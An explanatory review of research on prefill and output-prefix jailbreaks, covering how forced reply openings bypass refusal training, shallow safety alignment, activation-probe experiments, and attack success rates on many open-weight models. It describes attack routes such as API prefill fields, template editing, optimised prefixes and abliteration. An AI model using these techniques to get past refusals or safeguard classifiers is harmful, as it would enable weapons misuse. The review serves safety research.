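# How well classifier-based safeguards resist prefill and output-prefix attacks on language models

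## What are prefill attacks and classifier-based safeguards?

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first few words of a language model's reply, usually words that sound like the start of a helpful answer, so that the model will continue from there and answer a request it would normally refuse. A safeguard classifier is a separate component that scores text, or the model's internal activity, for harm and can block a reply however it begins. Companies that serve models over the internet often train the model to refuse and also put classifiers around it. A prefill attack targets the refusal training. Whether it also gets past the classifiers depends a good deal on who is running the model and what input the classifiers receive.

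### How a model comes to continue a reply it did not begin

A chat model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), though the user sees two parties taking turns. Developers first train a base model on an enormous body of text, then train it further on text laid out as messages. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that the model still works by continuing a sequence of tokens after this chat training. A piece of code called the chat template turns the messages into a single sequence and puts special tokens around each one to mark whether it comes from the system (the operator's standing instructions), the user, or the assistant (the model itself). These markers are only a convention, and two chat models built on the same base, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, use different ones.

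To get a reply, the software adds the marker that opens an assistant turn. The model then generates tokens one at a time until it produces an end marker. If the software omits the opening marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

The assistant's turn doesn't have to be empty when generation starts. If the sequence already contains six words of an assistant message and no end marker, the model will produce the seventh. Hugging Face's library has a setting that strips the end marker from the last message so that the model extends it.

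Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, put the difference into symbols. Let $x$ be the request and $y_t$ the $t$-th token of the reply. Normally the model $M$ draws its first token from $P_M(\cdot \mid x)$ and each later one from $P_M(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ stands for everything it has written so far. With a prefill, somebody else fixes the first $k$ tokens, $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, and the first token that the model draws for itself is

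$$y_{k+1} \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k}).$$

Prefilling moves the model's starting point past where refusals usually begin, but leaves the request and the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) unchanged. The formula also has no term for who wrote the prefix, so forced tokens enter it the same way as the model's own.

Developers had good reasons to want prefilling. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide for Claude users, recommends starting the reply with a single curly bracket so that the model skips the pleasantries and outputs JSON, a data format that other programs can read. Starting with a character's name in brackets similarly steers role-play. In an example from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the user asks for the Latin word for ant and offers three lettered options. The prefill supplies an answer that stops just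 before the letter, and a one-token limit makes the model return only "C". Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* adds resuming interrupted replies and refreshing context in long conversations. It also lists avoiding unnecessary refusals among the common uses, which uses the same technique as the attack but on requests the model should have answered.

### Three routes to a chosen opening

An output-prefix attack makes the model's reply begin with text the attacker chose. The most direct method is prefilling, in which the attacker inserts the opening into the reply, but an attacker who controls only the prompt can also try to get the model to write that opening itself.

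An attacker who downloads a model's weights can write the start of its response. *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* (Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023) requires only that the attacker can get a next-token prediction for any input. Anyone who runs the weights on their own machine can do this, since they can edit the sequence after the chat template has been applied. No retraining is necessary. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before the answer, and Hugging Face's library lets the user prefill that reasoning separately, so an attacker can choose to start either the reasoning or the answer. The weights also give access to gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. An attacker can use them to search for a more effective opening than a person would think of.

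An attacker without access to a model's weights may still be able to prefill its reply through an API, the interface through which programs send requests to a hosted model. The provider's server applies the template but accepts an unfinished assistant message as the last message in the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Create a Message*, models that support prefill continue the reply immediately from that message. The attacker needs an account and control of the field for that message. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, used this field against several Claude models of the time.

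Providers differ on whether they offer prefill. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, documentation for a library that passes requests to many providers, lists DeepSeek's hosted chat model as supporting it. A reply in the forum thread *Add_generation_prompt and continue_final_message parameters* says that the hosting company Groq supports it too. Anthropic has withdrawn prefill for its newer models, from Claude 4.6 on, which return an error instead. The one narrow exception is that after a refusal, a customer who retries the request on another model may in some cases carry over the partial text that the refusing model had already sent. The newer models still accept invented assistant messages earlier in the conversation, which may influence the reply but do not determine how it begins.

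An attacker with only a chat window can ask the model to start its answer with a given prefix. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) studied an attacker who writes the user's message but cannot change the system prompt, the message history or the weights. Their attack tells the model to begin with certain innocuous-looking words and then respond to the harmful request. The choice of words matters. When they replaced their prefix with a plain greeting, GPT-4 no longer produced the harmful answers.

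This route is less certain than the other two because the model has to generate the opening and may refuse at the first word. To improve the odds, Andriushchenko and colleagues appended a 25-token string to the request and changed it at random for up to 10,000 rounds, keeping each change that made an affirmative first word more likely. This required an API that reports token probabilities, which a chat window doesn't provide, but not access to the weights. Similarly, Anthropic advises legitimate customers who have lost prefill to move the text from the prefill field to the prompt, by quoting the interrupted reply in the user's message and asking the model to continue, which the model can refuse to do.

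The literature has several names for these attacks, and they don't all cover the same techniques. In July 2023, Wei and colleagues called the prompt-only version "prefix injection". That December, Vega and colleagues introduced "priming attacks" for response openings that a user of open weights inserts directly. Their openings went slightly beyond agreeing to the request and stopped mid-sentence, on the theory that a model has trouble refusing from that point. By April 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues were using "prefilling attack" for attacks through either the API field or an edited template, and "prefill attack" is now the usual term.

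The newest name is sockpuppetting. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) defines it as a hybrid, in which gradient optimisation finds a string that goes at the start of the assistant's turn. But Struppek and colleagues cite the paper under an earlier title, which described jailbreaking "without optimization", so in texts from early 2026 the word may mean a plain prefill.

### Refusal training and the classifiers around it

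Refusal training fine-tunes a model on examples until it declines harmful requests. This changes the model's weights, so any copy of the weights includes the effect. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis point out that the harmful knowledge from the original training text is still there, and that refusal training only makes the model less likely to reveal it. A prefill attack is one way to extract that knowledge.

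A safeguard classifier is separate from the model that generates the reply. The operator's software sends text to the classifier, gets back a score, and uses it to decide whether to let the text through. A classifier that is itself a language model is usually called a guard model. Examples include Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard.

Classifiers differ mainly in what they read. An input classifier reads the user's request, and an output classifier reads the reply without the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a system at Anthropic that combines the two. If a user asked for an answer in a private code, the reply would look like harmless nonsense to the output classifier, so the team trained the input classifier to catch requests that set up such a code.

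An exchange classifier deals with that problem more directly by reading the request and the reply together. Struppek and colleagues used two guard models this way, although as judges in an experiment and not as live protection. Each received the original harmful request and the text the target model generated, without the prefill.

A streaming classifier scores a reply while the model is still writing it and can stop it midway. "Streaming" refers only to timing, so an output classifier can also be a streaming one, as Sharma and colleagues' is. An activation probe uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token, rather than text. It applies a small, often linear function to them to estimate whether something harmful is going on. Sharma and colleagues mention that the labelled examples they generated for their classifiers could also train linear probes.

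All of these produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score leads to a block. In Sharma and colleagues' streaming classifier, the score after $T'$ tokens is an estimate of

$$p(y = 1 \mid t_{1:T'}),$$

the probability that the complete reply will turn out to be harmful ($y = 1$), given the tokens $t_{1:T'}$ so far. The software cuts the reply off at the first token where the estimate passes the threshold. It cannot take that decision back, so one high score in the middle of a long and harmless answer is enough to ruin it.

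With a lower threshold, a classifier catches more harmful replies and catches them sooner, but it also stops more harmless ones. The false positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that a classifier wrongly flags. A detection rate is hard to interpret without it, because a classifier that blocked everything would detect every attack. Sharma and colleagues report that an improved version of their system raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about four more in every thousand requests. This only approximates a false positive rate, since some of those refusals may have been correct. An earlier prototype, which they had built to be as robust as possible, refused far more often.

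### What counts as a successful attack

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, under a stated judge and a stated number of attempts. Both conditions do a lot of work. Suppose that an attacker makes $n$ attempts at each request $r$ in a set $R$, and that the judge gives the $i$-th answer a score $h(r,i)$ between 0 and 1. If an answer counts as harmful from some cut-off $c$ upwards, then

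$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{i \le n} h(r,i) \ge c\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if at least one attempt reaches the cut-off and 0 otherwise. The rate can only go up as $n$ grows. In the most generous of Struppek and colleagues' measures $n$ is 115 (23 kinds of prefill with five variants of each) and $c$ is 0.8.

The choice of judge can matter just as much. When Vega and colleagues tested their attack on a small Llama-2 model, Llama Guard labeled 66% of the replies harmful, while one of the researchers, reading the same replies by hand, labeled 91% harmful. They attributed the gap to apologetic phrases in the replies, which Llama Guard classified as refusals even when the harmful content was also there. Papers also define success differently. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer, regardless of quality, while Andriushchenko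 and colleagues required a score of ten out of ten from GPT-4. Success rates from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking which judge and definition of success each paper used.

Serious misuse calls for a more demanding concept, the universal jailbreak, which is a single method that works on most or all harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues require it to work reliably on the vast majority of queries and to elicit highly detailed and specific information. They reason that someone without expertise who wants to carry out a long technical process needs many answers and cannot tell which are wrong, so one lucky answer would not help them much.

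Prefill attacks are natural candidates for universal attacks, because a program can generate a suitable opening from the wording of any request. But a high attack success rate does not by itself show that an attack is universal. If a request counts as a success when any of 115 attempts works, the rate can reach 100% even if no single method works on more than a fraction of the requests.

An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to get past a particular defence. An attack written for an unprotected model and run unchanged against a classifier is not adaptive with respect to that classifier, so its failure is weak evidence that the classifier would stop a determined attacker.

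### Who can enforce what

Refusal training is built into a model's weights, but classifiers protect only the systems that run them. Struppek and colleagues note that anyone who runs a model locally can switch off its input and output filters. The user can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing, which makes a prefill unnecessary.

A company can block prefill and enforce a classifier only on servers it runs, whether or not the model's weights are public. Vega and colleagues note that a service is protected from their prefill attack, even if it serves an open model, when it applies the template on its own machines and accepts user text only in the user's message. Similarly, a company that hosts a public model can put any classifier around it, but it can't control what people do with their own copies.

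| Deployment | Ways to a chosen opening | Safeguards the operator can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with prefill | A partial reply in the API field; an instruction in the prompt | Refusal training; every type of classifier; activation probes; limits on what a prefill may contain |
| Hosted, without prefill | An instruction in the prompt only | Refusal training; every type of classifier; activation probes |
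| Downloaded weights | Direct editing of the token sequence, including openings found with gradients; an instruction in the prompt | None against the person running the model, who can switch off external classifiers and fine-tune away the refusal training that comes with the weights |

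## Why do a few opening words undo a refusal?

A refusal is itself a piece of text, and the model generates it one token at a time like any other. The probability of a complete reply $y$ to a request $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the product can be split after any number $k$ of them:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_{1:k} \mid x)\; P(y_{k+1:T} \mid x, y_{1:k}).$$

The chance that a model gives a harmful reply with a given opening is the chance that it starts with that opening, multiplied by the chance that it then continues with the harmful content. Refusal training can make such replies rare by lowering either chance. In a prefill attack, the attacker supplies the opening, so only a low chance of continuing can still prevent the harmful reply.

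Suppose that a hypothetical model, asked for something harmful, starts a refusal 98% of the time and a helpful-sounding answer the other 2%, and that it always finishes a refusal it has started. Four tokens into a helpful-sounding answer, it has only a 4% chance of turning towards a refusal at the fifth token and another 6% chance of doing so later. The remaining 90% of those replies are harmful. Without a prefill, the model gives a harmful reply $0.02 \times 0.90 = 1.8\%$ of the time. If an attacker prefills the four tokens, it gives one 90% of the time.

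More training could cut that 1.8% to 0.18% by making either the helpful-sounding opening or the harmful continuation ten times rarer. A test that counted harmful replies without using prefills would give the same result for the two resulting models. Under the prefill, however, the first model would still produce harmful replies 90% of the time, and the second only 9%.

Words in the reply seem to count for more than the same words in the request. The formula doesn't explain this, since the model conditions on both. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues varied the position of a short, readable piece of adversarial text and found it far more effective at the beginning of the output. The chat format is a plausible reason, because training teaches the model to respond to text after the user's marker and to continue text after its own.

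### How deep refusal training goes

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that refusal training changes the base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of the reply, which is enough to produce a basic refusal. They call this shallow safety alignment, whereas a deeply aligned model could recover from a harmful start. The paper acknowledges that other researchers had already noticed similar token-by-token patterns, but it brought them together under one name and used them to explain several attacks. It won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes the shallowness of current models as already known.

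The experiments used the base and chat versions of two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. The harmful requests came from HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 judged the answers. The refusals were very uniform. Llama's chat version began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma's with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

Qi and colleagues then reversed the prefill attack by prefilling the start of a refusal in base models, which had received no safety training. Without a prefill, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. Prefilling "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced those rates to 2.1% and 1.0%. The least effective of the five refusal openings they tried still reduced Llama's rate to 16.4% and Gemma's to 14.1%. A base model is trained on text that contains many apologies, so it can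 predict how they usually continue. Developers could therefore make a model look almost entirely safe by training it only to begin its answers to harmful requests with a refusal.

That shows that a shortcut exists, but not that anybody's training took it. To find out, the team compared each chat model with its base model one position at a time. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 write a harmful answer to every request, fed these answers to both models, and measured how far apart the two sets of predictions were before each token. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

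$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})},$$

where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions. In the toy example, if the base model would start a refusal 30% of the time against the chat model's 98%, the divergence at the first token is about 1.09 (counting only the two kinds of opening). If both models turn back with a probability of 4% at the fifth token, the divergence there is zero.

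The real curves had this shape, with much higher divergence over the first few tokens than later on for both model families. However, a chat model differs from its base model because of all its chat training, not only the part that teaches refusal, so the curves alone can't show how much of the early difference has to do with safety.

A more direct test was to prefill the first $k$ tokens of those harmful answers and let the chat models continue. Without a prefill, the models refused almost every one of these requests. As $k$ grew, the attack success rate climbed quickly from near zero to over 50%.

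Fine-tuning gave similar evidence. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama's chat version on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The updates changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens. If refusal depends mainly on those tokens, that would help explain why so little training could remove it.

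The thesis also covers attacks without a prefill. Some, like the one by Andriushchenko and colleagues, search for a string that makes an affirmative opening more likely, which raises the first factor instead of bypassing it. Others sample many replies with more randomness until one doesn't refuse. In the toy example, the probability that a hundred ordinary samples include at least one harmful reply is $1 - 0.982^{100}$, or about 84%.

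### How literally to take "a few tokens"

The first token is a good indicator of refusal but not a perfect one. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's refusals of harmful requests with its replies to jailbroken versions of the same requests. In about 10% of the pairs, the refusal and the harmful answer began with the same word. A reply that starts with "I" could still become a refusal or a harmful answer, and measuring only the first token would miss the difference.

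Nor does ordinary safety training leave the later tokens completely untouched. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training pushes down each token of an unsafe reply:

$$\delta(t) = \log \frac{p_0(t)}{p_1(t)},$$

where $p_0(t)$ is the probability that the model without safety training gives to the $t$-th token of that reply, and $p_1(t)$ is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to it.

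Under direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, $\delta$ averaged 3.3 between positions 20 and 100. With natural logarithms, that means a typical token of the unsafe reply became about 27 times less likely than before. But $\delta$ is measured on one particular unsafe reply, so a model can become much less likely to write that exact text and still write another harmful one. The paper's own training method raised the average to 9.0, and *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) also reports a trained model whose divergence from its base stays high well into the reply, so it seems developers can change how far into a reply training has an effect.

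### Why training neglects the later tokens

Qi and colleagues trace the shallowness to the replies used in training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates replies written by people. Hardly anybody would write a reply that starts explaining how to do something harmful and then breaks off to refuse, so the model gets no examples of recovering. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model is rewarded or penalised for replies it generates itself. Once it has learned to open with an apology, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training can hardly penalise what comes after one. When Qi and colleagues added examples of such recoveries to the training data, the models often became more robust, which further supports their explanation.

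*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) makes a more general argument based on autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue a text the way it began. Once a refusal has started well, the model will mostly complete it, so training has little to correct at later positions. The paper proves that, under this assumption, small changes to the weights barely affect predictions at late positions. The learning signal therefore concentrates around the tokens that start the refusal, and the proof does not depend on the training objective.

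If this is right, the model's tendency to continue as it began causes the problem in two ways. It makes a refusing start seem sufficient during training, and it leads the model to complete a harmful one during an attack.

### What happens inside the model

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, looked beyond the model's outputs to its internal activations during a prefill attack, and changed them to see what would restore refusal. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a public benchmark, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. The prefill was a three-word affirmative phrase. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model refused.

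| Model | Parameters | Refusal without prefill | Refusal with prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| Phi-3-medium | 14 billion | 1.00 | 0.15 |

Six different affirmative openings all reduced refusals, so the exact phrase was not essential. The refusal rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 37%, and to 7% or less for most of the openings.

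Kwon counted refusals by searching the replies for a fixed list of phrases. This is easy to repeat, but a reply without any of the phrases might be a polite evasion or gibberish instead of a harmful answer. Of 50 replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B under attack, 48 had no refusal phrase, and 45 of those were harmful on a manual reading. For the other three small models, the harmful share was between 69% and 95% according to an automatic rule. The drop in refusals in the table therefore mostly reflects a real rise in harmful answers, at least for the small models.

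After a prefill, the model's activations still encode that the request is harmful, but this information no longer leads to a refusal. In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a prefill cannot change what the model computed while reading the request. Kwon trained an activation probe on the last token of the request, and it separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly.

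The probe also gives a direction in activation space from "harmless" towards "harmful". During the attack, Kwon added this direction back at chosen positions in Qwen2.5-1.5B's reply. These positions fell within a 22-position window made up of the prefill and the 18 tokens generated after it.

| Where the harm direction was added | Refusal restored |
|---|---|
| Whole window | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
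| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Onset alone | 9% |

Applying the signal to the early part of the window restored as many refusals as applying it to the whole window, while applying it to the late part restored almost none. Further runs with other boundaries showed that the first third was enough. When Kwon left out the prefill and changed only the generated tokens, at most 3% of refusals came back, so the signal has to be applied to the prefill too. The "first half" in the paper's title means the prefill and about seven more tokens, not the first half of a full-length answer.

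Changing a model's activations can also make it refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. Kwon first replaced the entire activation at the onset with the average one for harmful requests, and refusal returned to 100%. But the average activation for harmless requests had the same effect, so the replacement was probably just disrupting the model's text generation. In a stricter comparison, run at a fixed setting, the harm direction restored 48% of refusals, against an average of 14% for random directions of the same size. Some random directions reached 60%, however, so the effect is only partly specific to harm.

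A second experiment transplanted the whole refusing state. Kwon averaged the activations early in the reply when the model was refusing normally, subtracted the average under attack, and added the difference to new attacked replies. Kwon computed the difference from 260 requests and tested it on 100 others. Adding it over the first half of the reply brought refusal back to 74%, compared with 78% for the whole reply, 13% for the onset alone and 0% for a random change of equal size. On Phi-3-mini, adding it over the first half brought refusal to 69%. Refusals of harmless requests under the same prefill rose only from 12% to 18%.

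This striking result is easy to overinterpret. When a model is writing an apology, its activations must encode that fact, among other things. Adding them to another reply could push the model towards apologetic words without affecting whatever mechanism normally decides to refuse. Kwon raises this objection to a similar injection elsewhere in the paper, arguing that it tests what can be read from the activations, not what the model actively computes. The transplant does show that an early change is enough to reverse the attack, and that the change has to involve more than a single direction.

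### Suppressed or outweighed?

The affirmative words in a prefill might suppress refusal by switching off a safety mechanism inside the model. Alternatively, the mechanism might stay active but be outweighed by the model's tendency to continue the text so far. The behaviour would look the same from outside, but the repairs would differ. A suppressed mechanism might need only to be released, while an outweighed one needs strengthening at positions where training has put little weight on refusal.

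Kwon tested this by interfering with attention, the operation through which a model uses earlier tokens to compute the next one. Kwon cut the links from the first nine or so generated tokens back to the prefill. In a control, Kwon instead cut links to words in the request that had received the same total attention. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, cutting the links to the prefill raised refusal from 3% to 24% and lowered the share of replies with harmful content from 51% to 18%. In the control, refusal was 1% and the harmful share was 50%. Cutting the links to the prefill later in the reply made almost no difference.

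This result alone is consistent with both explanations. The prefill may have been suppressing a safety mechanism until the cut ended the suppression, or the cut may have made the harmful text incoherent, so the model fell back on a habitual response.

Kwon repeated the cut on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has had no safety training and so has no refusal mechanism to suppress. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, and stayed at 64% in the control. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, it fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% in the control. Harmful continuations therefore depend on the prefill in much the same way with or without refusal training. Kwon concludes that the prefill works mainly through ordinary text continuation, and the base-model results are the best evidence for this.

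Several smaller findings support this explanation. When the forced opening introduced a poem instead of the requested material, the model almost never refused, but it continued from that opening and produced no harmful instructions. After a one-word affirmative prefill, adding the harm direction restored 86% of refusals, but after a long opening that introduced detailed instructions, it restored only 6% to 12%. With a weaker opening that allowed either refusal or compliance, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and was somewhat more likely to refuse those the probe scored as more harmful. This is consistent with the harm signal and the context having opposing effects on refusal, although the sample is small and the requests also varied in topic and severity.

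The base-model control has a limit, though. It shows that the attack doesn't need suppression in order to work, but it can't show that suppression is absent from the chat model, where a safety mechanism does exist. Kwon looked for a remainder by tracking where the probability went when the cut made the harmful continuation less likely:

$$\text{concentration} = \frac{\Delta p_{\text{refuse}}}{-\Delta p_{\text{comply}}}.$$

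In the chat model, 0.24 of the lost probability went to words that begin a refusal, compared with 0.03 in the base model. Safety training has evidently added a tendency to refuse that appears when the prefill's influence weakens. This could be a suppressed refusal mechanism becoming active again, or a refusal could just be the most probable text for a chat model once it is no longer following the prefill. The measurement can't distinguish between the two. A more precise test found that the added tendency does not operate through the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, at the early positions of the reply, but it did not explain what causes the tendency.

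In the attention experiment, about three quarters of the replies still contained no refusal after the cut. This is partly because the model computes its first free token at the last position of the prefill, so the cut comes too late to affect that token, and later tokens can pick up the prefill's influence through it. On the 7-billion-parameter chat model, the cut did not increase refusals (20%, against 24% without it), although harmful content disappeared. This result counts against the idea that a refusal is waiting to be released, and fits better with a fallback that differs from model to model.

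It is unclear how far the finding extends to larger models. It comes from one independent researcher. The full set of interventions covers only Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini, and the base-model control covers only the Qwen family. The two larger models in the first table resisted the prefill better than the small ones, and Kwon says nobody has tested the mechanism in frontier models, where safety training is heavier. Kwon proposes training two models that differ only in whether refusal is shallow or deep, then cutting the same attention links in both, which would help settle the question.

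## How often do prefill attacks succeed when no classifier stands in the way?

The largest open models generally don't resist prefills well, although the two larger models in Kwon's experiments resisted them better than the small ones did. Struppek and colleagues at the research non-profit FAR.AI attacked 50 open-weight models from six developers and got harmful answers from every one. They ran the models locally, so no provider's filter could interfere.

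### Fifty open models

Each model received the 179 unambiguously harmful requests in ClearHarm, a benchmark that focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team used 23 kinds of prefill, which it calls strategies, and none imitated the habits of a particular model.

The best-strategy rate is the share of requests for which the most successful strategy worked in at least one of its five variants. The all-strategies rate is the share for which at least one of the 115 openings worked. An answer counted as a success only if two guard models both rated it as strong help with the harmful request.

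A model might answer some of these requests without a prefill if asked often enough, so the team also sent every request 115 times without one. They split these attempts into 23 groups of five and used the best group as the baseline for the best-strategy rate. They used all 115 attempts as the baseline for the all-strategies rate. The table gives the results for six large, recent models, in percent of requests.

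| Model | No prefill, 5 attempts | Best single strategy | No prefill, 115 attempts | All strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (0528 update) | 53.6 | 96.1 | 83.2 | 99.4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8 | 91.6 | 8.9 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning skipped | 14.5 | 90.5 | 29.6 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6 | 87.2 | 7.3 | 97.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6 | 73.7 | 16.2 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6 | 32.4 | 0.6 | 75.4 |

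With all strategies available, the attack worked on at least 96% of requests for every model except Qwen3-Next Thinking. These best-strategy rates slightly overstate the attack's success, because an attacker wouldn't know beforehand which strategy suits a given model. But the strategy with the highest average across these six models still worked on 73.7% of requests.

The baseline matters most for DeepSeek-R1, which gave harmful answers to 83% of the requests without any prefill, so prefills added only 16 points. On StrongREJECT, a second benchmark with 313 requests about subjects such as disinformation, hate and violence, its rate rose from 22% without a prefill to 90% with all strategies.

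With so many attempts per request, occasional errors by the judges could also inflate the success rate. If they wrongly counted one refusal in a hundred as harmful, about 69% of requests would look like successes even for a model that refused every time. The baseline shows that this didn't happen with refusals: Qwen3-Next Thinking wrote 20,585 replies without a prefill, and only one of the 179 requests got a reply that both judges counted as harmful.

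The judges could still have overrated vague answers. A manual inspection found mistakes in both directions, but too few to change the overall picture. The team did not check whether the harmful instructions were correct, which would take sensitive expertise. They expect most of them to be correct because the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. The requests were also fairly general, so these results don't show how well a prefilled model would help with a difficult, specialised step in a weapons project.

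Size alone did not protect a model. Among the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models, the all-strategies rate was 96.6% for the smallest (1 billion parameters) and 97.2% for the largest (405 billion). A difference would be hard to see in rates this close to 100%, but the best-strategy rates were also similar, at 87.2% and 91.1%.

Without a prefill, the largest model was clearly safer than the smallest. Five attempts got harmful answers to 23.5% of requests from the largest model and 64.2% from the smallest. The larger model's greater tendency to refuse had little effect once the attacker prefilled the start of its response, as one would expect if refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens.

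In one family, Qwen3-2507 Thinking, the all-strategies rate rose with model size, from 69.8% at 4 billion parameters to 84.4% at 235 billion. Part of the rise could come from larger models writing more useful answers, which pass the judges' threshold more easily. Struppek and colleagues conclude that a model's vulnerability depends more on its training than on its parameter count.

Someone who has the weights can also edit them to remove refusals, a technique called abliteration. The team tested abliterated versions of three models without prefills, making five attempts per request. The success rates were 78.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98.3% for GPT-OSS-120B, close to the rates that all the prefill strategies together achieved on the original models.

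The answers differed in quality, however. When GPT-5.2 compared pairs of harmful answers for clarity, completeness and depth, it preferred the prefilled answers for GPT-OSS in 86.9% of cases, but the abliterated versions' answers for the two Qwen3-Next models in 85.8% and 92.2% of cases. So people with the weights of a Qwen3-Next model can often get a better answer from abliteration than from prefilling, and for them prefilling adds less danger than you would expect from the success rates alone.

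### Why a specific opening works better than a general one

Averaged over the six models in the table, a generic promise to help worked on only 19.6% of requests, while a promise that named what the user had asked for worked on 47.1%. The three best strategies were more elaborate and averaged between 67% and 74%. Openings that mentioned the subject of the request did consistently better than those that didn't, and openings that garbled the text mostly failed.

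Struppek and colleagues did not test why, but a likely reason is that the model continues a prefill as it would any other text. After a generic promise, it can still sensibly offer a safer alternative, ask a question or politely change its mind. If the opening already names the harmful material and starts to introduce it, most of those continuations would read oddly, and the material itself is the natural continuation. This explanation also fits Kwon's finding that refusal was harder to restore after a long, detailed opening. On this explanation, garbled openings fail because fluent instructions would rarely follow them.

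A developer who tested only generic openings would miss most of the vulnerability. Tailoring prefills to a single model raised success rates further. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the rate rose from 32.4% with the best general strategy to 54.8% with tailored prefills.

### What a reasoning stage changes

For most of the reasoning models, the team placed the prefilled text at the start of the reasoning. When an attack on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 or Kimi-K2-Thinking succeeded, the harmful content typically appeared almost entirely in the reasoning, and the final answer was often a refusal.

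Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes. On inspection, the reasoning was usually well organised, often with step-by-step instructions or working code. Counting them as successes seems right when the user runs the model locally and can read everything it writes. On a hosted service, it would depend on whether the provider shows the reasoning to the user.

The judges also seem to have disagreed about replies of this kind. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best-strategy rate was 87.7% with GPT-OSS-Safeguard as the judge and 97.2% with Qwen3Guard, but only 32.4% when both had to label the same reply a success. For Qwen3-Next Instruct, which has no reasoning stage, the three figures were 88.8%, 99.4% and 87.2%. A reply that contains both instructions and a refusal is harder to label, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Qwen3-Next Thinking may therefore be less robust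 than it looks, since its all-strategies rate of 75% would be 95.5% or 100% with only one judge, depending on which was used.

GPT-OSS resisted prefilled openings in its reasoning much better. Even with all strategies available, GPT-OSS-120B gave harmful answers to only 25.1% of requests. After a compliant opening, it usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed, then refused in the final answer. Models with shallow refusal training rarely recover this way. GPT-OSS probably did so because it had learned to weigh requests against rules while reasoning, which kept a refusal likely well after the first few tokens. Struppek and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

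The resistance disappeared when the team made the model skip its reasoning and placed the opening in the final answer. The next table compares this setting with the ordinary one for three models, again as a percentage of ClearHarm requests.

| Model | Reasoning | No prefill, 115 attempts | Best single strategy | All strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Kept | 0.6 | 17.3 | 25.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Skipped | 29.6 | 90.5 | 100 |
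| Qwen3-14B | Kept | 40.2 | 55.3 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Skipped | 7.8 | 89.4 | 96.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (0528 update) | Kept | 83.2 | 96.1 | 99.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (0528 update) | Skipped | 14.0 | 66.5 | 93.9 |

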